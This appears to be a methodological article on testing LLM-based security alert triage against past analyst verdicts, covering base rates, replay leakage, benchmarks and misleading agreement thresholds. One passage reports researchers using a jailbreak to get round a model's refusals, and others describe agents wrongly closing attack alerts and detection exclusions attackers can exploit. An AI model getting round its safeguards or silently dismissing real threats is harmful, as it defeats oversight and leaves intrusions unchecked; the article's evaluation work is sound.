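# Testing automated security triage against past analyst decisions when the truth arrives late

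## What automated triage decides and what its records show

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Detection tools send it alerts about events such as a login from an unexpected country, a server that starts scanning its neighbours, or a file that resembles known malware. Triage is the first decision about each alert: whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Junior analysts used to do this work, but software now does part of it. The newest products use large language models (LLMs), which can search logs and write up a finding much as an analyst would.

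Before an organisation lets an automated triage system close alerts unsupervised, it will want to know how many alerts about real attacks the system would close by mistake. It can test the system on past cases, but these record what analysts decided, and analysts make mistakes too. Proof of what really happened can take months to arrive, or may never arrive.

### One alert from detection to closure

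At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois through a user account that had no password. By 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files to the server. Neither step set off an alert, and the first alert came only when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the break-in in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* and counted 1,101 alerts by 07:11, when an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off. Outside confirmation that one of the files was malicious came about an hour later. The forensic copy of the server dates from 23 December, six weeks after the break-in.

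At the start of such a case, the analyst receives only a timestamp, the network addresses involved, a category and some metadata. The analyst adds context by looking up whose machine it is, whether anyone has reported the address before, and what else happened in the same hour. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do this first pass, Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 handles forensics and hunts for attacks that no alert flagged.

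The analyst then picks a verdict. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a study of cooperating LLM agents for triage, uses a typical set. An alert is either actionable and becomes an incident, or non-actionable for one of four reasons: the behaviour was suspicious but expected, the detection rule was flawed, the data were wrong, or the evidence was insufficient ("undetermined"). Classing undetermined alerts as non-actionable matters to an evaluator because it groups alerts that nobody could resolve with alerts that somebody had explained.

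The amount of detail logged varies a good deal. The dataset that Wei and colleagues collected from working SOCs holds the raw telemetry for each alert, the analyst's actions, the queries and their results, the intermediate reasoning and the final verdict. They note that earlier datasets offered only coarse labels. An evaluator who has only a verdict and a closing time cannot tell whether the analyst closed the alert after careful investigation or after a glance.

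Other security queues have the same structure. Employees report suspicious emails, and someone decides which are phishing and which are merely unwanted. Mail and endpoint filters hold back suspicious files, and someone decides which to release. Scanners and outside researchers report vulnerabilities, and someone decides which reports to reject and which to pass to engineers.

### Why the recorded decision is only a proxy

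An evaluator would like to know three things about any alert. The system's decision is what the software did, or would have done. The recorded decision is what the human analyst decided at the time, as logged in the case system. The true status is whether the activity behind the alert was an attack, regardless of what anyone decided. Ndichu and colleagues give each its own symbol, and they also allow for alerts on which no analyst ever made a decision. There may be many of these. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of their alerts.

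Recorded decisions are plentiful, so developers train and test systems on them. The same paper describes AACT, a system that learns to replicate analysts' triage decisions and dismisses clearly benign alerts on its own. Such a system also learns the mistakes the analysts share, and those mistakes count as successes when it is tested against the same analysts' records.

Time pressure is one reason the records may be wrong. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes how alert volume, frequent false alarms and haste degrade analysts' attention and the consistency of their decisions. Under that load, according to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely on the severity score that the tool assigned.

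A recorded analyst decision may do little more than repeat the alerting tool's output. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied 74,909 production alerts with analyst verdicts and found that one field, the category the tool had assigned, predicted the verdict with an AUC of 0.995. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen threat ranks above a randomly chosen benign alert; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The categories may be excellent, the analysts may follow them, or earlier verdicts may have shaped them, a loop that Ghifiardi and Rachman want audited before anyone deploys on such data. The 0.995 figure needs some caution, since the same paper reports an AUC of only 0.798 for a regression that used this field and six others, which is hard to reconcile with 0.995 for the field alone.

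Alerts can also lack evidence needed to judge them, so even a careful analyst may reasonably close one on what is available and be wrong. NCSA's monitoring tool, for example, merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert and drops the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only about half of 14.4 million alerts until they went back to the raw connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

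An analyst also records a closure code, a reason selected from a list to close the case. The quickest code to select is not always the accurate one, and even an honest choice can be ambiguous. "False positive", for example, can mean that the tool was wrong or that it fired correctly on behaviour the organisation considers legitimate. Practitioners who spoke to Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* attributed most of their "false positives" to such correct alarms, called benign triggers.

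An analyst's decision often records whether an alert needed action rather than whether the activity was hostile. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested *REFINE*, a triage agent, on a large company's alerts. Their labels are analysts' daily dismiss-or-escalate conclusions, which they say reflect that company's assets and appetite for risk "rather than a universal ground truth". For example, one indicator of attack had once called for escalation, but analysts could dismiss it after the firewall began to block it. The activity was just as hostile as before, but it no longer required action. When Chen and colleagues report that their agent caught every threat in three of four later test periods, they mean every alert that analysts had treated as a threat.

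Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, find the same substitution in many fields. For example, a hospital wants to predict medical need, but its model predicts the cost of care because that is what its database records.

An alert's true status can also be unclear. Yang and colleagues count something as a true attack only if it compromised a system or caused damage. The NCSA intruder had scanned the centre on five separate days about a month before the break-in, raising five alerts, and under that definition the scans were attack attempts. An organisation has to decide whether closing such alerts counts as a mistake before it scores any cases, because attempts outnumber successful attacks by thousands to one.

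### The two-by-two table

If the true status of every alert were known, a system that can only close or escalate alerts would produce four counts. The example below uses invented figures of a million alerts, 100 of which are real attacks.

| | Real attack | Not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| System closes | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

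Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real attacks that the system escalates, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are missed attacks. Specificity is the share of harmless alerts that the system closes, here 989,901 of 999,900, or 99%. Each measure is calculated from a single column of the table.

Predictive value is calculated along a row and measures how often a given output of the system is correct. The positive predictive value is the share of escalations that are real attacks, which is 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of closures that are harmless, which is 99.999%. A system that closed every alert would miss every attack and still have a negative predictive value of 99.99%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would also be 99.99%.

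Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because correct closures dominate the formula. He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for at least four different quantities, including the share of attacks missed, and use "detection rate" almost as inconsistently. The problem persists in Wei and colleagues' paper, which defines the false-positive rate over non-actionable predictions that disagree with the ground truth. Read literally, that would make it a count of wrongly closed alerts. It is safer to ask for the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and calculate the rates oneself.

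### How rare real attacks are

The predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues put it at about 0.01% of daily alerts, based on the NCSA study's single measurement in one organisation. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of 14,429,534 network alerts to true attacks between December 2020 and July 2022, which is about 0.008%, or one alert in 13,000.

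The database break-in accounts for 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts, and two other intrusions account for the remaining 13. The figure "0.01% of daily alerts" is therefore an average that matches no actual day, since almost all of the 578 days in the data had none of these alerts and one night had over a thousand. A system's score also depends heavily on whether sensitivity is measured by alerts or by intrusions. A system that escalated all 1,101 alerts from the database server and missed both other intrusions would have a sensitivity of 98.8% by alerts and 33% by intrusions. A system that escalated one alert from each intrusion would have done everything the SOC needed, but its sensitivity by alerts would be 0.3%.

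The figure is also a lower bound. Yang and colleagues could not explain 23.7% of the alerts and say that missed attacks may be among them. They had only network alerts, none from individual machines, and NCSA runs a far more open network than most companies do. Four of the 11 true attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert; users or other parties found them. No triage system could have caught those four, because triage starts from an alert.

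The share of threats can be much higher in other datasets. Analysts had recorded 50.3% of Ghifiardi and Rachman's alerts as threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the high share to the alerts having already passed through a system that collects and filters events. The labels are also analysts' recorded decisions, so the true share may differ. If both base rates were accurate, a system with the sensitivity and specificity in the table above would have a positive predictive value of about 99% on their data and under 1% at NCSA. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a precision figure that a vendor measured on someone else's alerts.

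### Two errors with different costs and different visibility

False escalations waste analysts' time. At Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the 9,999 false escalations in the table would take 833 hours. NCSA would generate a million alerts in about 40 days, so a team of nine would together waste nearly 21 hours a day. A missed attack leaves an intruder inside, and Ndichu and colleagues call the potential damage unbounded. They say that production filters are typically allowed to miss under 2% of attacks.

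False escalations can also lead to missed threats, because analysts with too many escalations to review start to miss things themselves. A system that escalates every alert has perfect sensitivity, but it leaves analysts to review every alert, as they did before triage was automated.

Wrongly closed alerts are also harder to notice than false escalations, a difference that gets less discussion and may do more harm. An analyst usually opens a false escalation the same day, sees that it is harmless and complains. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review. If it was an attack, the SOC finds out only when the intruder does something more noticeable or when a user or an outsider calls, if it finds out at all. A team that tunes its system on reported errors will therefore be correcting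 almost entirely for false escalations, and will keep adjusting the system to close more alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues gave five standard designs of LLM agent 1,247 alerts from a recorded scenario, 225 of them attack-related, and every design closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents were especially prone to close an attack alert when their searches had returned nothing, and they gathered no stronger evidence before closing than before escalating. A more elaborate design by the same team cut the misses to 3.1%. The team could measure these misses only because the attack events in the recording were annotated. In a live SOC, without those annotations, the mistaken closures would have looked like correct ones.

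### How much authority software already has

A triage system has live authority when its decisions can take effect without prior human approval. Simple rules have had this authority for years. Starting in 2020, NCSA let an automatic router block traffic that matched high-confidence patterns, and the router handled 44.9% of alerts without an analyst. Yang and colleagues later attributed roughly two in five of those alerts to benign causes.

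According to their sellers, LLM-based systems now also have authority to close investigations. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026), a security provider's description of its own product, says the system closes at least 95% of investigations by itself and sends the rest to a human. The company requires human approval for irreversible actions such as quarantining a user, and says that a fully autonomous SOC is still impossible. It also claims 99.3% agreement with a customer's analysts over 12,000 investigations in two weeks, and describes those cases as its own operating evidence. That rate implies about 84 disagreements, but it doesn't show who was right in them or how often the system and the analysts both closed a real attack.

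UnderDefense describes its safety model as AI that collects context while the customer decides. That description fits only the 5% of alerts left to the customer, because the AI decided the other 95% by closing them. Closing an alert is not on the company's list of actions that need human approval, although closing a real attack that nobody looks at again can do as much damage as a wrong quarantine.

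Medicine and lending have worked with this gap in their records for decades. A doctor who sends a patient home untested does not learn from that visit whether the patient was ill, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Later testing could still reveal the patient's illness, just as later investigation could reveal an intruder behind a closed alert, but a refused loan has no repayment history to check.

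## Testing the system on past cases

A replay runs the triage system on old alerts, using only the evidence that existed when each alert arrived, and compares its decisions with what the organisation now knows. It takes few resources and puts nothing at risk, so it usually comes before any test on live alerts. It is also easy to get wrong, because people and tools keep adding to a record after the case closes, and much of what they add makes the right answer easier to find.

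### Setting up the replay

The evaluator starts by choosing a period of past alerts. A recent period matches today's detection rules and attackers, but an older one has allowed more time for hidden intrusions to be discovered. The period also has to be long. NCSA's 578 days of alerts included only three intrusions, so a month picked at random would probably have contained none. It makes sense to add every confirmed incident the organisation has on file and to score those separately.

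A random sample would consist mostly of alerts from the noisiest rules. For their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues sampled benign alerts by detection rule and attack alerts by phase of the attack, with a fixed random seed so that every system was tested on the same 1,247 alerts. They stayed close to the original mix, so successful mail logins still made up about a third of the sample. An evaluator in a working SOC doesn't know which alerts were attacks, but can sample by rule and by recorded decision, and take proportionally more of the rare types. Recording each sampling fraction lets the evaluator weight the results to match the real queue.

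Next, each alert needs a cut-off, set at the moment the live system would have run. The system should see the logs, asset list and case history only as they stood then. If its searches can reach past the cut-off, they may return evidence of how the attack unfolded. ALERT-BENCH feeds recorded logs into a working search platform in time order and keeps their original timestamps, so an agent has to look for evidence around the alert much as an analyst would.

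If the organisation has since deleted the logs behind an old case, the replay may record a miss that the live system would not have made. ReAct, one of the agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, searches, reads the result and then decides what to search for next. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The evaluator should leave out cases whose logs have been deleted and report how many there were.

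The system must not have access to the analyst's verdict, notes, closure code or follow-up tickets. ALERT-BENCH keeps its labels outside the search interface, which is safer than telling an agent not to look at them. Adjusting the prompts also requires cases separate from the test set, and Tsegai and colleagues set aside 170 alerts for this.

LLM agents can decide the same alert differently from one run to the next. Begimher, Leo and colleagues averaged ten runs in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Amazon Web Services, and found standard deviations of one to three percentage points. Averages and totals can hide changes in individual decisions. When Tsegai and colleagues ran the same 300 alerts through two different models, the models produced identical counts of hits, misses and false alarms but disagreed on two alerts. A live system normally decides each alert once, so the evaluator should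 also count the attacks the system missed in any run.

Finally, the evaluator should store every output, including the queries, results, errors and exact model version. The figures for ReAct's empty searches come from stored transcripts and depend on those transcripts distinguishing queries that failed from queries that ran and found nothing. The evaluator should also log refusals. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped with policy-violation errors when asked to analyse security incidents, and they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, to make it finish. A SOC is unlikely to do that in production, so it should score a refused alert according to what the live system would do with it.

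### Leaks that flatter the result

Triage systems often look up a file, address or domain in a threat-intelligence service, which collects what the security industry knows about it. A lookup made today returns what is known now, even if the alert is a year old. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the answers can change. It covers 1.1 million files submitted between 2012 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a site that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% had gained at least five detections by the last scan, and only 0.25% had lost that many. No product had flagged 6,873 of the malicious samples when they first appeared. A lookup would have helped least with these files at the time, so a test that replays old alerts with today's answers overstates its value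 most for them.

To keep later information out of the replay, the evaluator can answer lookups from responses saved with the original case. If nobody saved them, the evaluator can run the replay with and without lookups and compare the results. Some of the difference will reflect legitimate help from lookups, but an attack that the system caught only because of a report dated after the alert should not count in its favour.

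Case fields leak in a similar way. Analysts raise a severity, correct a category or link an incident number long after triage, and an export of the case system shows only the final values. A severity of "critical" in such an export may therefore reflect the outcome of the investigation. The audit log shows when each field changed, so the evaluator can restore the earlier value or drop the field. Without an audit log, it helps to test how well each field alone predicts the recorded decision. This test would expose the category field in Ghifiardi and Rachman's alerts, which predicts the decision almost perfectly, and the evaluator would then have to find out when that field is filled in.

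A language model may also have read about the incident during training. After a well-known intrusion, researchers publish the addresses, file names and methods involved, and a model can recognise them without investigating. Jajodia and colleagues built part of their benchmark, SIABench, from public training exercises with published solutions. To make these harder to recognise, they paraphrased the descriptions, replaced the names of companies and users, and gave files neutral names, so that "steal.pcap" became "capture.pcap". They also tested the models on tasks published after the models' training data ended, which is a stronger safeguard because there were no published solutions to memorise. A SOC can split its replay at the date the model's training data ended and compare sensitivity before and after. Changes in attacks over time could also explain a difference, so the SOC should also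 swap the addresses and names in its best-known cases for invented ones and see whether the verdicts change.

Systems that learn from earlier verdicts can be trained on labels that contain knowledge from the future. Miller and colleagues showed that the usual practice of training on older cases and testing on newer ones does not prevent this. Suppose every antivirus product passes a file in January, and several of them flag it as malware in June. A detector running in February could only have learned that the file was harmless. A researcher who downloads the labels in June and tests the detector on February's files will have trained it on a verdict that did not exist until June. Temporal label consistency requires training labels, as well as training cases, to predate the test cases.

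Miller and colleagues retrained a malware detector every week and measured its performance with two sets of labels. With the labels available at the time, it caught 72% of malware while flagging 0.5% of harmless files. With labels collected months later, it appeared to catch 91%. Dividing the files at random instead of by date added only one percentage point, so date order alone had removed almost none of the inflation.

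The same thing can happen to a triage agent that looks up similar closed cases. If an analyst closed a case in January and reopened it in June as an attack, the agent should see the January verdict when it triages February's alerts. The June verdict is still the right one for scoring. The 19-point gap comes from malware files, where labels can take months to settle. A SOC's gap will depend on how often it revises its verdicts.

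### Alerts that never reached the record

Even a perfectly frozen record contains only the alerts that the detection rules raised. When a rule fires too often on harmless activity, someone usually adds an exclusion, such as "ignore this if the backup program did it". After that, matching activity raises no alert, so no analyst decision is recorded and a replay can't test the system on it.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied what happens to exclusions after people add them. It examined 8,234 changes made over nine years to the logic of 2,355 rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. The study's software counted a change as a narrowing if the exclusions grew and the rest of the rule covered no more than before. It found 1,642 such changes and 304 that withdrew exclusions. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed,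 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years.

They expected maintainers to revisit an exclusion sooner if it weakened the only rule for an attack technique, but found no sign of this. Only 71 exclusions weakened such a rule, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Some exclusions are easy to exploit. An attacker without administrator rights could satisfy 64.1% of those that name a file path just by choosing the right filename. Others are very broad. One rule watches for programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies of a disk, which ransomware does just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folders from this rule and left a comment asking users to replace the exclusion with the specific applications they run. The exclusion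 was still there three and a half years later.

The counts are approximate. One author checked a sample of 120 changes by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 detected narrowings that could be judged, but more than a fifth of the whole sample could not be judged from the text alone. SigmaHQ is also a public library rather than a working SOC, so no organisation can use the study to work out how many alerts it is losing.

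The sensitivity measured in a replay therefore covers only attacks that still raised an alert. An older test period may also contain kinds of alert that today's narrower rules would no longer produce. Because each Sigma rule checks one log record at a time, a team that has kept its raw logs can look for attacks that raised no alert by running the rules over the old logs with the exclusions switched off and investigating a sample of the extra alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would start with the exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy, which make up about one in eight of those that name a path.

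### Staged attacks

Past cases include few real attacks, and only the ones that somebody found. Evaluators can add more by staging attacks in a controlled environment and giving the system the resulting alerts and logs. Because they carried out the attacks, they know the true status of these cases without relying on an analyst's verdict.

Begimher and colleagues started from 129 incident patterns in their company's response records. For each one, they built a cloud environment like the original and attacked it from a separate account. A language model generated variations with different names, regions and techniques, and engineers rejected about 15% of them as unrealistic or having too little evidence. This produced 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's legitimate work. The team's own agent detected 97.1% of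 the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms.

The rejection rate is uncertain even as a description of these cases. The paper also gives rates for four types of incident, from 47.8% for malicious files to 82.7% for misconfigurations, and their average, weighted by number of cases, is 68.6%. The 794 cases provide less information than 794 unrelated ones would, because about six came from each pattern.

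The comparison with people is weaker still. Begimher and colleagues put experienced analysts at 85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection, but they took those ranges from operational data and did not test analysts on the same cases. Operational data cannot include attacks that analysts closed and nobody found later, so the analysts' real detection rate could be lower. On the other hand, the benchmark's designers made sure that investigating each harmless case would turn up clear evidence that it was harmless, and analysts often don't find such evidence in real work. The agent may be better than the analysts, but this comparison can't establish that.

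ALERT-BENCH takes its attacks from public recordings of staged intrusions. The simplest of the five standard agent designs, which made up to three searches before deciding, performed best. Asking an agent to check its own answer made the results worse. One design caught 121 of the 225 attack alerts before it reviewed its decisions and 67 afterwards.

AIDA, the design by Tsegai and colleagues that missed only 3.1%, divides the work among separate agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five standard designs. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but all 31 were false escalations, so it caught no additional attacks. In a smaller test on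 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, at less than a fifth of the computing cost, so better evidence-gathering probably explains most of the drop in missed attacks.

The sample also covers a narrow range of attacks. Scans of a web server account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and in Yang and colleagues' terms most of those would be attempts rather than successful attacks. AIDA missed all three alerts about other scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the 96.9% sensitivity is mostly sensitivity to web scanning. On a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

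SIABench has two small sets of alerts, each with a slice of recorded network traffic for the model to examine. One set contains 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, and the other contains five attacks and 30 false alarms. A model that caught all five attacks in the smaller set could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

Developers have since released newer models to replace OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Tsegai and colleagues used for their main comparison, and the models Jajodia and colleagues tested: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Begimher and colleagues describe theirs only as a frontier LLM, so readers can't tell how old it is. Performance also depends on more than a model's age. With AIDA's design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test,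 while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9.3% of the attack alerts. A buyer should test the exact model the product will use, and test again when the vendor changes it.

### From benchmark scores to a real queue

Attacks make up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench, but their share of a real queue may be closer to 1 in 10,000, roughly what Yang and colleagues found at NCSA. The table applies the benchmark's detection and rejection rates to a million alerts at that lower share.

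| | SIR-Bench cases | A million alerts, 1 in 10,000 real |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated | 461 | 97 |
| Attacks closed | 14 | 3 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 85 | 265,973 |
| Harmless alerts closed | 234 | 733,927 |
| Share of escalations that are attacks | 84% | 0.04% |
| Share of closures that are correct | 94% | 99.9996% |

The same agent goes from being right in five out of six escalations to about one in 2,700. For one escalation in ten to be a real attack, it would have to reject 99.91% of harmless alerts instead of 73.4%.

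A vendor could truthfully advertise that over 99.999% of closures are correct, even though the agent still misses 2.9% of attacks, as it did in the benchmark.

The conversion is an illustration rather than a forecast. Begimher and colleagues built their harmless cases to resemble attacks, so an agent would probably reject a larger share of an ordinary queue, where many alerts are easier. The attacks may also differ. An organisation can get its own figure by measuring sensitivity on staged attacks in its own environment and the share of alerts escalated in a sample of its real queue.

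### Comparing with a trivial baseline

A score means little without the score of a very simple method on the same alerts. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small language model built for security work on 1.59 million alerts from the same family of recordings that ALERT-BENCH uses. He grouped the alerts by machine, alert type and five-minute window, which gave 47,064 groups, 1,621 of them linked to attacks. The model had to pick about a quarter of the groups for review, and it kept 6.0% of the attack-linked ones. Ranking the groups by the number of alerts in each, with no model, kept 42.4%.

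A random choice would have kept about 25%, so the model did much worse than chance. Much larger models from the same company did little better, reaching at most 8.1%. All the models saw only the type of alert and a rough count, and had no logs to search. Mayoral-Vilches presents the result as evidence against triage from so little information. Without the simple ranking for comparison, a reader might have taken 6.0% to mean only that the task was hard.

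In ALERT-BENCH, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A baseline that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false escalations. AIDA caught 96.9% with about a dozen false escalations, and the five standard designs did far worse. The comparison is unfair to AIDA, because one can choose those two rules only after seeing the answers, but it shows that a high score on this sample requires very little investigation.

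A fair baseline uses only information from before the test period. The evaluator could rank alerts by the tool's severity score or by alert count, or give each alert the verdict analysts most often gave to alerts from the same rule in the previous few months. Each method should escalate as many alerts as the system under test, since any method catches more attacks if it escalates more.

Ranking by number favours attacks that produce many alerts. At NCSA it would have put the database break-in at the top of the queue and could easily have placed the other two intrusions far below it, so the evaluator should count intrusions as well as alerts here. One of the larger models that Mayoral-Vilches tested kept only 7.8% of the attack-linked groups, but those groups came from 30 of the 48 attack stages in the recordings.

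## Comparing the system's decisions with the analysts'

After a replay, the evaluator has two decisions on each past alert, the system's and the analyst's, and usually no proof of which was right. There are several ways to measure how well the decisions match, and the most popular one can give a useless system an excellent score.

### Measuring agreement

The figures in this example are invented and are used again in later sections. Analysts triaged 10,000 alerts and escalated 100. In a replay, the system also escalates 100, 50 of which the analysts had escalated.

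| | Analysts escalated | Analysts closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| System closes | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of all alerts on which the system and the analysts make the same decision. Here they agree on 50 escalations and 9,850 closures, or 9,900 of 10,000 alerts (99%). Positive agreement is the share of the analysts' escalations that the system also escalates, here 50 of 100 (50%). Negative agreement is the share of the analysts' closures that the system also closes, here 9,850 of 9,900 (99.5%).

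Raw agreement is high because the analysts closed nearly all the alerts. A system that closed all 10,000 without reading them would match the analysts on 9,900, so it would also have 99% raw agreement, but its positive agreement would be zero.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for matches that would happen by chance. If the system and the analysts each escalated 1% of alerts independently of each other, they would both escalate 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them and both close 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so they would agree on 0.9802 by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

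κ = (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the system that closes everything, chance agreement is 0.99, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa exposes the useless system but is hard to compare across queues because it depends on how common escalations are. If the analysts and the system had each escalated 5,000 alerts and still disagreed on 100, raw agreement would again be 99%, but kappa would be 0.98. When escalations are rare and both sides escalate about the same number, kappa is very close to positive agreement, which is easier to explain.

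A system that escalated every alert would score 100% on positive agreement, so that figure should be reported with a second one, such as the total number of escalations. Tsegai and colleagues similarly advise reading missed attacks together with the share of alerts sent to analysts. Some papers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of positive agreement and the share of the system's escalations that analysts also made. Both are 50% in the example, so F1 is 0.50. Wei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.78 on actionable alerts for CORTEX, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools.

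All of these figures depend on a small number of escalations. With 50 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for positive agreement runs from about 40% to 60%, even though the test covered 10,000 alerts.

### Why positive agreement is not sensitivity

Positive agreement has the same formula as sensitivity, with the analysts' escalations in place of the real attacks. Many security papers calculate positive agreement but call it sensitivity or recall. Wei and colleagues, for instance, call the recorded triage outcomes the ground truth and report recall against them.

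Developers of medical tests often compare a new test for a disease with an older test that makes mistakes of its own. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting positive and negative percent agreement in such cases, and keeping the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with an accepted reference standard. The guidance covers tests with two possible results, and a decision to escalate or close an alert also has two. FDA still lists the guidance as final, but its recommendations are not binding, even on makers of medical tests.

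The distinction matters. Suppose a full investigation of all 10,000 alerts in the example would find 75 real attacks.

| | Alerts | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both escalated | 50 | 40 |
| Only the analysts escalated | 50 | 10 |
| Only the system escalated | 50 | 5 |
| Both closed | 9,850 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 75 |

The system escalated 45 of the 75 attacks, so its sensitivity is 60%. The analysts escalated 50, so theirs is 67%. The 50% positive agreement is not enough to calculate either figure.

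A perfect system would escalate the 75 attacks and nothing else. The analysts escalated 50 of those attacks and 50 harmless alerts, so the perfect system would match half of their escalations. Its positive agreement would be 50%, the same as that of the system that misses 30 attacks. A system that copied all the analysts' decisions would have 100% positive agreement and miss 25 attacks.

### The rule of 90% agreement

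Some vendors nevertheless treat agreement as the test for granting autonomy. UnderDefense's *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends running the AI in shadow mode until its "concordance rate" with human decisions exceeds 90% over 30 to 60 days. The company's *AI SOC Analyst* (2026) describes a four-week shadow phase that ends at "90% verdict agreement". Neither guide gives a formula, but Prasetya's *Agentic SOC in 2026*, a practitioner's version of the same advice, uses raw agreement, which is the number of agreements divided by the total number of agreements and disagreements.

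In the example, the system that closes everything passes this test by matching 99% of the analysts' decisions. The threshold allows 999 disagreements, so a system could also pass if it closed all 100 alerts that the analysts escalated and escalated 899 that they closed. Closing everything will pass in any queue where analysts escalate fewer than one alert in ten. It would fail where escalations are much more common, as in Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, where analysts recorded half the alerts as threats and closing everything would match only about half of their decisions.

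Prasetya recommends calculating agreement separately for each type of alert, because an agent might match analysts on 98% of "impossible travel" alerts (logins from two places too far apart for one person to have reached both) but on only 60% of alerts about data leaving the company. This is good advice, since an overall average can hide a type that the system handles badly, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare escalations. UnderDefense suggests starting with high-volume, simple types such as failed logins, and analysts probably escalate a very small share of those. Splitting the data also leaves fewer escalations of each type to judge by. If analysts escalated three alerts of one type and the system matched all three, its true rate of positive agreement could still be as low as 29%, at 95% confidence.

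Measuring agreement is still reasonable. It takes little work because both decisions are already in the logs, and the result is available the same day, whereas proof of an attack may take months. A low score can also reveal a problem. If the system disagrees with analysts on more than a tenth of a queue in which they close almost everything, it is probably escalating far too much, or one of its data sources has failed.

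A system that disagrees with the analysts may not account for how the organisation works. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in which researchers built an AI assistant while working inside a SOC, found that local practice strongly shaped triage and that final decisions depended on local knowledge. Comparing the system's decisions with those of local analysts tests whether it reflects some of that knowledge, which a public benchmark can't do. The comparison works only if the analysts decided without seeing the system's output. In the field study, analysts chose when to consult the assistant and whether to rely on it, so a match between its output and their decision might only have shown that they had followed it.

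Agreement above 90% is therefore a sensible condition for continuing a trial, but a poor reason to let the system close alerts by itself. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a system that closes every alert already scores 99% in the example. Requiring 90% positive agreement would reject that system, but it would also reject the perfect system, which scores 50%, and accept the one that copies the analysts' mistakes.

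A high overall agreement rate can hide poor performance on complex cases. UnderDefense's *AI SOC Analyst* puts AI accuracy on such cases at about 30%, without identifying the data. If complex cases made up 5% of a queue and the system matched analysts on 30% of those and 99% of the rest, overall agreement would be about 96%, comfortably above the threshold.

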